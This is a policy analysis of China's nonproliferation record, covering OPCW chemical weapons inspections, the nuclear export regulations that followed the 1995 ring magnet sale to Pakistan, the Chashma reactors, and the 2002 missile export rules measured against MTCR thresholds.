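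Whether Japan will meet the 2027 deadline is uncertain. Chinese delegates said Japan had cut its budget for the work by 22% in 2026, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The OPCW has been more even-handed. The chairperson of its Executive Council acknowledged both countries' commitment during a visit to the sites in 2024 (OPCW, 2024).

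On this subject, China wants more inspection. It has asked the OPCW to protect its budget for checking the destruction work and, as China put it in November 2025, to "reinforce its monitoring and verification efforts". The OPCW carried out 13 such inspections at about ten sites in China in 2024. Since 2013, China has also invited delegations from the Executive Council to see the work. The seventh visit, from 31 August to 5 September 2026, brought the Director-General and diplomats from 12 countries to Jilin, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 7, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

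China therefore does not object in principle to foreign inspectors on its territory, but its interests differ between the two kinds of inspection. Inspections of abandoned weapons put pressure on Japan, which also pays for their destruction, and an excavation site reveals little about China's industry or military. Industry inspections take up Chinese companies' time and expose their processes to outsiders.

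### What China wants from the OPCW

In its 2023 paper on industry verification, China supports the inspection system but proposes changes that would often reduce the burden on its own companies. It asks the OPCW to simplify procedures, write clearer guidelines for declarations and give inspectors less discretion in judging results. It also says member states should approve any temporary measure by the OPCW's staff.

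Plants that handle a group of phosphorus chemicals known as Schedule 2B04 now make up 60–70% of all declared Schedule 2 facilities. Manufacturers increasingly use these chemicals in flame retardants because older products containing chlorine or bromine raise health and environmental concerns. China argues that many of these plants pose little risk and that the OPCW should inspect them less often, which would also help it clear a backlog. The Convention ties the frequency of Schedule 2 inspections to risk, so the argument has a basis in the treaty. But the group is on Schedule 2 because some of its members are precursors of nerve agents, and a plant's risk depends on its equipment as well as its current product.

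China has also proposed changes to how the OPCW selects ordinary organic chemical plants for inspection. The OPCW gives priority to plants it has never inspected. In 2023 it expected the number of countries with uninspected plants to fall from 50 to 30 within five to eight years. Inspections would then concentrate on countries with large industries, such as China. The OPCW's staff call this shift a "tipping point". China suggests treating a plant as uninspected again once enough years have passed since its first inspection, which would bring smaller countries back into the selection. For repeat visits, it suggests choosing plants where inspectors left with open questions or where production has changed significantly. Whatever China's motives, choosing repeat visits this way would make better use of scarce inspectors.

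China is much less flexible when the OPCW assigns blame for chemical attacks. In June 2018, after supporters failed to get consensus, a special session of the member states voted to let the organisation identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. China and 23 other states voted against it. According to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China also opposed decisions on Syria's possession and use of chemical weapons in 2020 and 2021, and voted against the OPCW's budget for five years running because it paid for the work of assigning blame.

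Shen repeated the objection in March 2026, arguing that the investigators who attribute attacks exceed their mandate under the Convention. Supporters of attribution could answer that a ban means little if nobody may name the state that broke it. China has kept paying its contribution despite this objection, and by July 2025 it was paying over 20% of the OPCW's budget, according to China (2025). It accepts inspectors who check a plant against its declaration under agreed rules, but resists letting an international body judge a government's guilt. It also wants the OPCW to return to deciding by consensus, which would let a single state block such powers.

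### US doubts about China's compliance

When China joined the Convention in 1997, it declared that it had once run a small offensive chemical weapons programme. The OPCW verified the destruction of the production facilities. China maintains that it ended the programme and now works only on defence against chemical attack, which the Convention allows.

The United States did not fully believe this at first. NTI traces how its view changed:

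- The State Department's compliance report for 2001 concluded that China had an active offensive research programme, undeclared facilities and possibly a stockpile.
- In 2005 the department no longer had enough information to say whether offensive research continued, but still believed that China could mobilise production.
- The 2010 report could not confirm that China had fully declared its past activities. It cited a spill of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, at a pharmaceutical factory that should have declared it.
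- By 2011 the department judged China's declaration of its past programme to be accurate.

These changes make the old claim of a hidden stockpile a weak basis for judging China today, though they do not show whether the early suspicions were wrong or the United States later received better information.

The current concern is Chinese research on toxins and pharmaceutical-based agents, which are chemicals related to medicines, such as powerful opioids, that can incapacitate or kill. The US State Department's latest annual compliance report drew attention to this research, The Washington Times (2025) reported in April 2025. Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, had raised "compliance concerns" about it at the OPCW in November 2024, citing its "potential dual-use applications". That wording falls short of accusing China of making weapons. The same research could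 serve medicine or defence, and whether it is legal depends on its purpose.

China generally responds to doubts about its compliance by saying that it opposes the research, development and use of chemical weapons by any country, and that every inspection has confirmed its compliance. The inspections cannot settle doubts about pharmaceutical-based agents, because many of these agents are not on the Convention's Schedules and routine industry inspections cover production sites above certain thresholds, not ordinary research laboratories. OPCW staff made a technical visit in June 2019 to the small Schedule 1 facility of China's Institute of Chemical Defence, but China had declared that facility.

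Defensive work also makes suspicion hard to dispel, because defending against chemical weapons requires expertise in them. The OPCW trusts a laboratory at China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to analyse samples, but the US Commerce Department sanctioned the academy in 2021.

### Undeclared sites and challenge inspections

A routine inspection can confirm that a declared plant broadly matches its declaration, and that inspectors saw no sign of undeclared scheduled chemicals during the visit. Repeated visits over many years would make it risky to use a large declared plant for weapons. They cannot show that a country has declared all its plants, or what its laboratories are doing.

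Syria is the clearest warning of how much can be missing from a declaration that inspectors have checked. It declared 26 sites connected with chemical weapons, and the OPCW verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria had declared. The United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* reports that, after the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW received information that more than 100 other sites may have been involved. Samples from one location that OPCW experts visited in November 2025 contained indicators of nerve agents (OPCW, 2026). In August 2026 the new authorities and the OPCW oversaw the destruction of 42 more munitions, which the UK Foreign Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* describes as part of the old government's programme. Syria was at war and had used chemical weapons, so its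 conduct is not evidence about China's.

Under the Convention, any member state with suspicions of this kind can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, declared or not. The accused government has no right to refuse. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. To protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, the government may cover equipment, remove papers or limit which rooms inspectors enter, but it must then try to answer their concerns in another way.

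No challenge inspection has ever taken place, in China or anywhere else, and the OPCW recorded no request for one in 2024. A government that requests one may have to reveal what its intelligence services know. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state also gains a diplomatic victory and may respond with a request of its own. The United States has instead published its doubts about China in annual reports, which do not oblige China to open any site to inspectors. Nobody therefore knows how China would treat inspectors who arrived at short notice at an undeclared military site.

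## The 1997 nuclear export regulations

China joined the NPT in 1992, but until 1997 it had no public regulation on how its companies should comply with the treaty's limits on nuclear exports. The government wrote one after a sale to Pakistan nearly led to US sanctions.

### The ring magnets

In late 1995 a subsidiary of the China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC), the state company that dominated the nuclear industry, sold 5,000 ring magnets to the Kahuta Research Laboratory in Pakistan. Kahuta used gas centrifuges, which spin uranium at high speed to enrich it. It was the main source of highly enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons and was not under IAEA safeguards. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with officials in both countries, gives the fullest account.

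The sale became public in early 1996, and Chinese officials contradicted one another about it. The Foreign Ministry dismissed the reports as rumours, though its officials privately admitted they had not known about the deal. CNNC officials acknowledged the sale but said the government had not approved it and that the magnets were too crude for centrifuges.

Yuan Jing-dong, a non-proliferation specialist, later wrote in the Taipei Times that the sale was "a clear violation" of China's commitments. Chinese negotiators disagreed, pointing out that China had not accepted the Zangger Committee's control list and that the list did not name ring magnets anyway. International dual-use controls covered the complete bearing that contains such magnets, but did not list the magnets separately. This defence was narrow, because the NPT restricts equipment specially designed to process or produce nuclear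 material, and the manufacturer had made these magnets to order for enrichment centrifuges.

A 1994 US law required sanctions on any country that had "wilfully aided or abetted" a non-nuclear-weapon state in acquiring a nuclear explosive or unsafeguarded weapons material. The harshest penalty would have cancelled $10 billion in Export-Import Bank loan guarantees for American companies doing business in China. The United States approved no new loans of this kind for three months while the two governments negotiated. Relations were already tense because China had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan that March.

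The decision on sanctions depended on whether China's leaders had known about the sale. US officials found no evidence that they had, and in May 1996 Secretary of State Warren Christopher decided against sanctions. In return, China reaffirmed its commitments, agreed to talks on export controls and made a new pledge on 11 May not to assist nuclear facilities outside IAEA safeguards.

The public statement did not mention magnets or define "assistance". The State Department said Beijing's private assurances specifically covered ring magnets, but a senior US official conceded that the two governments might define assistance differently. The pledge also left China free to help Pakistan's safeguarded facilities, although the United States wanted all nuclear assistance to Pakistan to end.

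### From the pledge to published rules

The pledge alone could not prevent another such sale, since the Foreign Ministry had not known about the first one. China had internal rules on nuclear exports, but according to Medeiros they included no licensing system, no reference to international control lists and no penalties, and they did not cover dual-use goods. The regulator, the China Atomic Energy Agency (CAEA), was part of CNNC. Senior officials often worked for both and carried a business card for each.

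The first remedy was the *Circular of the State Council Concerning the Relevant Issues in Strict Implementation* (1997), an order issued to ministries and companies on 27 May. It reserved nuclear exports for CNNC and other companies the government designated. It prohibited all companies and government departments from supplying nuclear or dual-use goods to unsafeguarded facilities, and from exchanging experts or technical information with them. The ban on exchanges addressed the US concern that visiting Chinese scientists might help Pakistan as much as equipment did.

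The circular set out extra checks for customers in countries outside the NPT, such as Pakistan, which had only some of its nuclear facilities under safeguards. The exporter first had to ask the CAEA whether the customer's facility was under safeguards. It then needed a certificate from the importing government on how the buyer would use the goods, and approval from the CAEA and the foreign affairs and trade ministries. The circular lists CNNC in brackets after the CAEA because the two were one organisation until the government separated them in 1998. Before then, a CNNC subsidiary would have asked its own parent company to confirm the customer's status.

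On 10 September 1997 the State Council issued the Regulations on the Control of Nuclear Export. They turned the May 1996 pledge into law by forbidding assistance to facilities outside IAEA safeguards. They also introduced licences, a review by several ministries, penalties and a control list. The list was identical to the list of nuclear goods used by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China had not yet joined.

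On 16 October China joined the Zangger Committee, the first supplier regime it had joined. According to the summary in the US State Department's *China's Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Export Controls* (1998), China's representative, Li Changhe, told the meeting that China prohibited any exchange of nuclear weapons technology or information with other countries. He also said that officials could refuse to let a company export an unlisted item if they had reason to believe it might contribute to proliferation.

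### The agreement with the United States

These steps removed obstacles to a nuclear cooperation agreement that China and the United States had signed in 1985. The agreement would let American companies sell reactors and nuclear technology to China. It had lain unused for twelve years because no US president would give Congress the assurances about China's nuclear exports that US law required. In talks that began in June 1996, the United States set four conditions:

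- China would end assistance to Pakistan's unsafeguarded facilities and nuclear explosives programme.
- It would join multilateral export control organisations.
- It would establish effective controls on nuclear and dual-use exports.
- It would curtail nuclear cooperation with Iran, even at safeguarded facilities.

The circular, the regulations and Zangger membership had largely satisfied the first three conditions by the time President Jiang Zemin met President Bill Clinton in Washington at the end of October 1997. Ending nuclear trade with Iran was harder because Iran belonged to the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections, so China considered the trade legal. Jiang finally agreed to cancel the sale of two 300-megawatt power reactors and a uranium conversion plant. China would complete a small research reactor and a factory for zirconium cladding, the metal casing for reactor fuel, and then end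 nuclear cooperation with Iran.

China made the promise on Iran in a written message to Secretary of State Madeleine Albright. China's nuclear export regulations do not mention Iran, and a country with Iran's safeguards status could qualify for exports under their general terms. The promise was therefore a political commitment that China could withdraw without changing its law. Medeiros found that China was still keeping the promise in 2001.

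The cooperation agreement took practical effect in 1998, after Clinton gave Congress the necessary certification. By 2002 Chinese companies had bought no American reactors under it. Medeiros concludes that Jiang made his concessions mainly to improve relations with Washington rather than to obtain nuclear technology.

In January 1998, within months of the new controls, US intelligence intercepted discussions between a Chinese nuclear trading company and Iran's Isfahan Nuclear Research Centre about hundreds of tons of anhydrous hydrogen fluoride. Uranium conversion plants use this chemical to make the gas that centrifuges enrich, and it can also be used to make sarin. The United States raised the matter in February, and Chinese officials investigated and stopped the deal. Because they acted on US information, the case does not show that China's own system would have caught the deal.

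### Dual-use goods

The September 1997 regulations covered goods made for nuclear use, such as reactors, fuel and enrichment equipment. Magnets and hydrogen fluoride are dual-use goods, a much larger group of products that also have ordinary industrial uses and are made by many companies outside the nuclear industry. China controlled nuclear dual-use goods under the May circular until June 1998. The State Council then issued separate regulations, *Control of Nuclear Dual-Use Items and Related Technologies Export* (1998), close to the deadline Li had announced in Vienna.

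Any company could export these goods if it registered with the foreign trade ministry and obtained a licence. The buyer had to promise not to use the goods for nuclear explosions or in unsafeguarded nuclear facilities, and not to pass them on without China's permission. The ministry and the CAEA had 45 working days to decide on an application, but there was no deadline if it went to the State Council.

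The 1998 regulations did not contain a full catch-all control. With the State Council's approval, officials could temporarily control a particular unlisted item, but they had to identify it first. The regulations did not require an exporter who suspected that an unlisted product was going to a weapons programme to apply for a licence. The ring magnet case had already exposed this risk, because no international list named the magnets separately.

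### The Nuclear Suppliers Group and full-scope safeguards

China applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in January 2004, and the group approved its membership that May at a meeting in Sweden. Lucas notes in *China Enters the Nuclear Suppliers Group* that China was the last of the five nuclear-weapon states to join. China had previously criticised supplier regimes as discriminatory cartels that kept technology from developing countries. Yuan argued that it had also avoided their rules to keep trading with Pakistan.

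The group's members may supply nuclear goods to a non-nuclear-weapon state only if it has full-scope safeguards, meaning that the IAEA inspects all its nuclear material. China's 1997 regulations required safeguards only at the facility receiving Chinese assistance, so a country could buy a Chinese reactor, place it under safeguards and still run an uninspected weapons programme elsewhere. The revised regulations closed this gap by requiring full-scope safeguards (Xu 2019, *China’s evolving nuclear export control regime*).

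The State Council amended the regulations on 9 November 2006, two and a half years after China joined the group. Its *Decision of the State Council on Revising the Regulation of the People's* (2006) requires the recipient government to have a full safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA. It exempts countries with voluntary safeguards agreements, which in practice means the other nuclear-weapon states.

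The State Council added the catch-all control on 26 January 2007 in its revised dual-use regulations (2007). Exporters needed a licence for unlisted items that might be used for weapons proliferation or nuclear terrorism, including any item the Ministry of Commerce had warned them about. They also had to set up internal controls and keep contracts, invoices and business letters for at least five years. These records could help investigators establish what a company had known.

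China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2004) said in April 2004 that the nuclear export system included a catch-all principle, almost three years before the dual-use regulations placed this duty on exporters. Officials may have refused exports of unlisted goods in the meantime, as Li had said they could. But a company would have struggled to learn its obligations from the published regulations.

*Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010), a later summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, presents full-scope safeguards and the catch-all control as changes to both sets of China's regulations. In the regulations themselves, full-scope safeguards are a condition only for nuclear goods, and the catch-all control appears only in the dual-use regulations. The table compares the two sets of regulations after the amendments.

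| | Nuclear goods, regulations as revised in 2006 | Nuclear dual-use goods, regulations as revised in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may export | Companies that the State Council designates | Any company registered with the Ministry of Commerce |
| Safeguards condition | Full-scope safeguards in the importing country | Buyer's promise not to use the goods in unsafeguarded fuel-cycle activities |
| Time for review | Two reviews of 15 working days; each office may take another 15 | 45 working days |
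| Deadline if the case goes to the State Council | None | None |
| Unlisted items | No catch-all control | Licence required if the exporter knows or should know of a risk |

The State Council's general dual-use regulation of 2024 has since replaced the 2007 rules, but the regulations on nuclear goods remain separate.

### How a company gets permission to export nuclear goods

Under the State Council's 2006 text, before Chinese officials approve a sale, the recipient government must promise not to use the Chinese goods, or any weapons-usable material produced with them, for a nuclear explosion. It must also physically protect the material against theft or attack. The recipient may not transfer anything to a third party without the CAEA's written consent, and the third party must accept the same obligations.

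The 2006 revision barred recipients from using Chinese enrichment plants or technology, or a plant based on that technology, to enrich uranium above 20% without the Chinese government's consent. According to the Arms Control Association's *China Updates Nuclear Export Regulations*, power reactors usually need uranium enriched to less than 5%, while weapons typically use about 90%. The cap allows civilian fuel production, but a government that broke its promise could use the same plant to enrich further. The regulations therefore also require officials to strictly restrict exports of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology.

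The designated exporter applies to the CAEA with the contract, an end-user certificate and proof of the recipient's assurances. If the CAEA approves, it forwards applications for nuclear material to the defence industry authority and applications for equipment, other reactor materials and technology to the Ministry of Commerce. When a sale could significantly affect national security, the public interest or foreign policy, these offices consult the Foreign Ministry and can refer the case to the State Council. After final approval, the Ministry of Commerce issues the licence.

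The process covers gifts, exhibitions, scientific cooperation and aid as well as sales. Since 2006 customs officers have been able to question whether a shipment needs a licence and make the exporter obtain a ruling from the Ministry of Commerce. The authorities can suspend an export if the recipient breaks its promises or if a danger of proliferation or nuclear terrorism arises.

The original regulations left penalties to "relevant laws". The revised version fines those who export technology without permission one to five times the value of the illegal business, with a minimum of 50,000 yuan, and lets officials confiscate the proceeds. Customs law governs penalties for goods, and serious cases can lead to prosecution. A fine that grows with the value of the sale should deter a large company more than the fixed fines in the chemical regulations.

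The system has changed less since 2006. The government updated the list of nuclear goods in June 2018, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs still listed the 2006 version of the regulations in August 2025. The defence industry authority is now called the State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence. *China Places Nuclear Technology on Updated Catalogue of Technologies Restricted from Export*, a guide by the law firm Pillsbury, still describes joint review by that authority, the CAEA and the Ministry of Commerce.

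In September 2025 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress passed an Atomic Energy Law, which took effect on 15 January 2026. It is a general statute for the nuclear industry and ranks above the State Council's regulations. It probably changes export licensing only modestly, because the 2020 Export Control Law already covered nuclear goods and the 1997 regulations set details such as the assurances a recipient must give and the review periods.

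### The Chashma reactors

Pakistan has never joined the NPT and accepts safeguards only at some of its facilities, so it cannot meet the full-scope condition. China has nevertheless kept building power reactors there, mainly at Chashma in Punjab province.

The first Chashma reactor, a 300-megawatt unit, caused little legal difficulty because it was under IAEA safeguards, which was all that China's commitments required in the 1990s. US officials worried more about an unfinished, unsafeguarded plant at the same site for extracting plutonium from spent fuel. Chinese engineers working on the reactor could have helped with that plant without attracting attention.

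China agreed to supply a second reactor in 2004, shortly before it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Arms Control Association says members need not apply the group's standards to contracts they completed before joining. This exemption covered the reactor, but the timing annoyed critics because the project did not meet guidelines that China was about to accept.

The third and fourth reactors were much harder to justify. When the plans became public around 2010, China said the reactors were part of nuclear cooperation it had agreed with Pakistan before 2004. The United States replied that China had not included them when it told the group in 2004 which Pakistani projects would continue, and that China needed the members' consent to add more. A broad agreement to cooperate is also weaker evidence of a prior commitment than a contract for a particular reactor. If a broad agreement were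 enough, a new member could exempt decades of future sales by signing one before it joined.

In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the full-scope condition, although India, like Pakistan, has nuclear weapons and remains outside the NPT. Pakistan and China had reason to see a double standard. However, the group's members agreed to India's exemption by consensus, after a long debate and in return for Indian commitments, and China did not obtain a similar decision for Pakistan.

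China's own regulations also weaken its argument. The 2006 text exempts countries with voluntary safeguards agreements from the full-scope condition, but it does not exempt earlier contracts. It took effect on the day it was published. Chinese law does not normally apply new rules to past acts, and that principle would protect the contract for the second reactor. It seems unlikely to protect exports under contracts that China signed years later.

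The dispute remains unresolved in 2026. The third and fourth reactors at Chashma have been running since 2016 and 2017, and China has also built two larger ones near Karachi. Construction of a fifth Chashma reactor, of about 1,200 megawatts, began in December 2024. China can block any decision against it in the Nuclear Suppliers Group because the group decides by consensus. The group also has no power to impose penalties.

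China's reactors in Pakistan are under IAEA safeguards, so these sales are consistent with the 1996 pledge and the original 1997 rule, but they conflict with the stricter condition that China added in 2006. Licensing is well suited to preventing deals like the ring magnet sale, which was small and which a subsidiary apparently made without the government's knowledge. It has not stopped the reactors, which are large state projects that China's leaders support.

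### Reporting to the IAEA

Other governments cannot see China's licence files, but the IAEA receives some information about China's nuclear trade. In 1991 China announced that it would report transfers of more than one effective kilogram of nuclear material to or from non-nuclear-weapon states. An effective kilogram is a unit that takes account of uranium's enrichment as well as its weight. In 1993 China voluntarily extended this reporting to all imports and exports of nuclear material, and to exports of nuclear equipment and related non-nuclear materials.

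China went further in December 1998, when it signed an Additional Protocol with the IAEA. These protocols give the agency more information than ordinary safeguards agreements and help it look for undeclared nuclear activities. China's protocol was the first for any nuclear-weapon state to take effect, in March 2002. In February 2002, the government had issued domestic rules on safeguards for nuclear imports, exports and foreign cooperation.

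A nuclear-weapon state can choose which parts of the standard protocol to accept. China's protocol mainly covers its nuclear dealings with non-nuclear-weapon states, and the IAEA can compare what China reports with what its customers declare. If China reports selling equipment that the buyer has not mentioned, the agency has a reason to question the buyer. The protocol is much less useful for checking China itself, because it does not cover the military programme. China also decides which civilian facilities to offer for inspection, and by April 2004 it had offered nine.

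## The 2002 missile export regulations

China's missile export rules grew out of bargaining with the United States, whereas its nuclear export rules are backed by a treaty and international inspectors. Between 1988 and 2000, Chinese leaders gave Washington a series of assurances about missile sales, usually in return for relief from sanctions or permission to launch American satellites. In August 2002, the State Council issued missile export regulations that drew on the standards of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a group China has never joined.

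### The 300 km and 500 kg threshold

The MTCR dates from 1987 and had 32 members in 2000. The main threshold in its shared control list, the Annex, is the ability to carry a payload of at least 500 kg at least 300 km. Wolfsthal (1994) explains in *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* that the founders wanted to stop the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Intelligence agencies estimated that a first-generation nuclear weapon would weigh at least 500 kg. The Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history, had a range of 300 km.

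Category I consists of complete missiles that meet the threshold, their major subsystems and the facilities for producing them. Category II covers components and materials, many of which also have civilian uses. For Category I missiles the guidelines call for a "strong presumption of denial", so officials approve a sale only in exceptional cases. In 1993 the members extended the presumption to missiles capable of delivering any nuclear, chemical or biological weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*.

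The guidelines are voluntary, but a 1990 US law required sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly supplied Annex items to a Category I missile programme in a non-member country, unless the president granted a waiver. Chinese companies could therefore lose American business for ignoring guidelines their government had not accepted.

Chinese officials thought the Missile Technology Control Regime was unfair. According to Medeiros, they objected that it was not a treaty, that China had no part in writing it, and that it left out strike aircraft, which can deliver the same weapons and which the United States sold abroad. President Yang Shangkun answered American criticism in 1991 with the proverb "Only magistrates are allowed to set fires." Wolfsthal agreed that the United States had a double standard on aircraft. But he doubted that taking part in the founding talks would have changed China's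 conduct, since other countries that joined the regime later had complied with its guidelines.

### The M-11 and the first assurances

China's missile exports began largely as a way to earn money. In the 1980s the government cut its military orders and told defence factories to support themselves. In 1984 one aerospace design institute began work on the M-9, a missile with a 600 km range that it intended only for export. Another unit started work on the shorter-range M-11 in 1985.

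The first major dispute about ballistic missiles was over China's sale of the DF-3, an older and much larger missile, to Saudi Arabia. In September 1988 China privately assured US Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci that it would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East. Carlucci offered to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites and declared himself "fully satisfied". He had not established what China meant by "intermediate-range", so nobody in Washington knew whether the assurance covered the M-9 or the M-11.

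In mid-1990 US intelligence detected that China had sold an M-11 training missile and a launcher to Pakistan. In May 1991 Chinese leaders told an American envoy that they had sold Pakistan some "short-range tactical missiles", but that these fell below the MTCR's limits.

China and the United States disagreed about how to read the threshold of 300 km and 500 kg. China counted only a missile's advertised range and payload. It advertised the M-11 with a range of 290 km (Wolfsthal gives 280 km) and a payload of 800 kg, so on this reading the missile fell just short on range. The United States pointed out that a rocket flies farther with a lighter warhead. It argued that the M-11 belonged in Category I because the missile would travel more than 300 km if Pakistan cut the payload to 500 kg.

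In June 1991 the United States imposed sanctions that barred two Chinese aerospace companies from buying American goods on the MTCR Annex for two years. It also stopped approving high-performance computer sales and satellite exports to China. Secretary of State James Baker visited Beijing that November and left with a promise that China "intended to adhere" to the MTCR's guidelines and parameters, which he took to cover both the M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese Foreign Ministry, however, said that China "may consider observing" the guidelines and parameters.

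Congress wanted a written commitment, and President George H. W. Bush asked Premier Li Peng for a letter in January 1992. China delivered the classified letter in February, and the United States lifted the sanctions. Baker told Congress that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to the M-11, but he acknowledged in a 1998 interview with Medeiros that the commitment probably did not cover that missile. Baker also wrote in his memoirs that the Chinese replaced "will observe" with "intends to observe" during the talks. He suspected that the foreign minister, Qian Qichen, was tactfully admitting that someone in China's defence industry might cheat.

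### The 1993 sanctions and the 1994 statement

The United States imposed the second round of sanctions in August 1993, after determining that Chinese companies had sent Pakistan Category II items for the M-11. China denied breaking its promise. It also refused to discuss its dealings with Pakistan unless the United States reversed its 1992 decision to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters, which China considered a breach of a 1982 US commitment. Wolfsthal suggested that the M-11 transfer might have been a response to the F-16 sale.

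In a joint statement of 4 October 1994, the United States agreed to lift its sanctions, after which China would export no ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying a 500 kg payload 300 km. The word "inherently" meant that a missile's advertised range no longer mattered, which resolved the dispute over the threshold in America's favour. According to the State Department's *Joint US-PRC Statement on Missile Proliferation* (1994), the ban went further than the MTCR, which only sets a presumption that such exports will be denied.

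However, the new ban covered only complete missiles, although the sanctions had punished a transfer of components. Both sides reaffirmed the MTCR guidelines in general terms, but the State Department listed Chinese control of missile-related exports under the current guidelines as still to be negotiated. *U.S., China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports* (Scherr, 1994), a US government news report, nevertheless described a ban on missiles "and their components".

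The two ministers also described the agreement differently in Christopher and Qian (1994), *The US and China*. Secretary of State Warren Christopher called the ban "global and verifiable", though the joint statement provides for no inspections or reports. Qian presented it as reaffirming what China had promised in 1992. Neither he nor his aides mentioned the M-11, and Wolfsthal noted that Chinese officials never conceded that the new definition covered it.

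American officials disagreed about what China had accepted. In 1996 the State Department said that China controlled exports in line with the MTCR's guidelines and Annex. By September 2000, according to a Senate committee, the department was arguing that China had accepted the guidelines but not the Annex. Without the Annex, a promise to follow the guidelines does not specify which components they apply to. It was also unclear whether China's promise extended to the stricter guidelines of 1993.

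This vagueness made agreement possible. In 1991 Deng Xiaoping wanted to end China's isolation after Tiananmen, and Bush needed results to defend his China policy in Congress. Each could announce a success without winning the argument about the M-11. But American officials described the promises to Congress as broader than they were, and then had to treat the next shipment as a violation. China could be precise when it chose, as in October 1997, when it promised not to export C-801 and C-802 cruise missiles to Iran. That left little room for argument about the weapon or the buyer.

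### The bargain of November 2000

Arms control talks stopped in 1999 after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and resumed in July 2000. By then US officials had concluded that Chinese companies had supplied Category I items to Pakistan and Category II items to Iran, so the law required new sanctions. The finding does not establish that China broke its 1994 ban on exporting complete missiles, because Category I also includes subsystems and production facilities, and the State Department did not specify what Pakistan had received.

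The two sides reached a deal in early November, and Presidents Clinton and Jiang approved it at a summit in Brunei. On 21 November China's Foreign Ministry issued a statement, reproduced in Disarmament Diplomacy's *China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements* (2000). China declared that it had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the 300 km and 500 kg threshold. It also made several promises about procedure:

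- It would publish export regulations and a control list, including dual-use items, "at an early date".
- All Chinese companies and individuals would need a licence to export anything on the list.
- Officials would consider the buyer, the intended use and the risk of diversion to nuclear-capable missiles.
- Exports to countries developing such missiles would get "special scrutiny and caution", even for unlisted items.

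Less than an hour later, the State Department waived the sanctions on Chinese companies and resumed processing licences for American satellites to fly on Chinese rockets. It sanctioned the Pakistani and Iranian buyers instead, although its spokesman, Richard Boucher, admitted that this would have very little economic effect.

Both sides had reasons to settle that autumn. Congress had just granted China permanent normal trade relations, and Scoblic (2000) reported in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* that one US official speculated Beijing was partly acknowledging the administration's work on the bill. Some senators were also pushing for a law that would require sanctions on Chinese companies selling certain weapons. An embassy spokesman, asked why China did not just join the MTCR, said it saw no rush and was still studying membership.

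The 2000 pledge was narrower than earlier ones in some respects. It covered only ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and it did not mention the MTCR. But the United States could easily tell whether China had kept its promise to publish a list. Publication took 21 months, during which the United States imposed new sanctions and the two governments held repeated talks. China published the regulations on 25 August 2002, two months before Jiang was due to meet President George W. Bush.

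### What the regulations required

The regulations' 24 articles, printed in Xinhua's *Full Text of China's Regulations on Export Control of Missiles* (2002), divided exports into two groups. Part I of the control list began with complete ballistic missiles, space launch vehicles, sounding rockets (which carry scientific instruments), cruise missiles and unmanned aircraft that "can be used to deliver" a 500 kg payload to a range of 300 km. This wording was closer to the American reading of the threshold than to China's original one, and the list included types of weapon that the 2000 pledge had left out. Exporters of Part I goods had to follow China's separate arms export regulations, which allow only authorised arms trading companies to export.

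Part II covered missile-related equipment, materials and technology. For civilian sales, exporters followed much the same procedure as for nuclear dual-use goods. They registered with the foreign trade ministry, obtained a licence for each deal and provided the buyer's promise about use and resale. They also had to identify the managers and staff handling the sale. If the goods were for military use, the arms export rules applied instead.

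The time limits were the same too, but the missile rules gave a role to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The Commission's offices could join the ministry's review, and exports with a significant effect on security or the public interest needed approval from both the Commission and the State Council. The military, which had earned money from missile exports in the 1980s, therefore had a formal say over them. If a buyer broke its promises or a risk of proliferation appeared, the ministry had to suspend or revoke the licence.

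Article 16 was a catch-all control on unlisted items, but it applied only if the buyer would use the item "directly" in a programme for a listed delivery system. A company selling general-purpose machine tools to a factory that supplied a missile programme could argue that the use was indirect. Another weakness, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*, was that a Chinese administrative law of 2004 did not allow officials to block an export on suspicion of diversion alone.

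Unlicensed exporters could face the criminal charges and administrative penalties common to China's export rules. In less serious cases, fines were one to five times the illegal income. Officials who neglected their duties or took bribes could also be punished.

Unlike the earlier pledges, the list let manufacturers and customs officers check whether a product needed a licence. Manufacturers could do this before signing a contract, and prosecutors could later show that a licence had been required. Foreign governments complaining about a shipment could point to a particular entry instead of arguing about what China had meant in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association, the list was virtually identical to the MTCR Annex. The main disagreement then became how officials applied it. In 2005 the association found that officials reviewing licence applications interpreted the military uses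 of dual-use technology very narrowly, especially for buyers in countries such as Iran.

### Promises that the regulations left out

The State Council wrote the licensing procedure into law, but not the limits on what China would sell. The table compares the main commitments and the MTCR guideline on Category I with the 2002 text.

| Commitment or guideline | Treatment in the 2002 regulations |
|---|---|
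| MTCR: strong presumption of denial for Category I missiles | Absent; officials decide under the arms export rules |
| 1994: no exports of ground-to-ground missiles above the threshold | Absent; such missiles need a licence |
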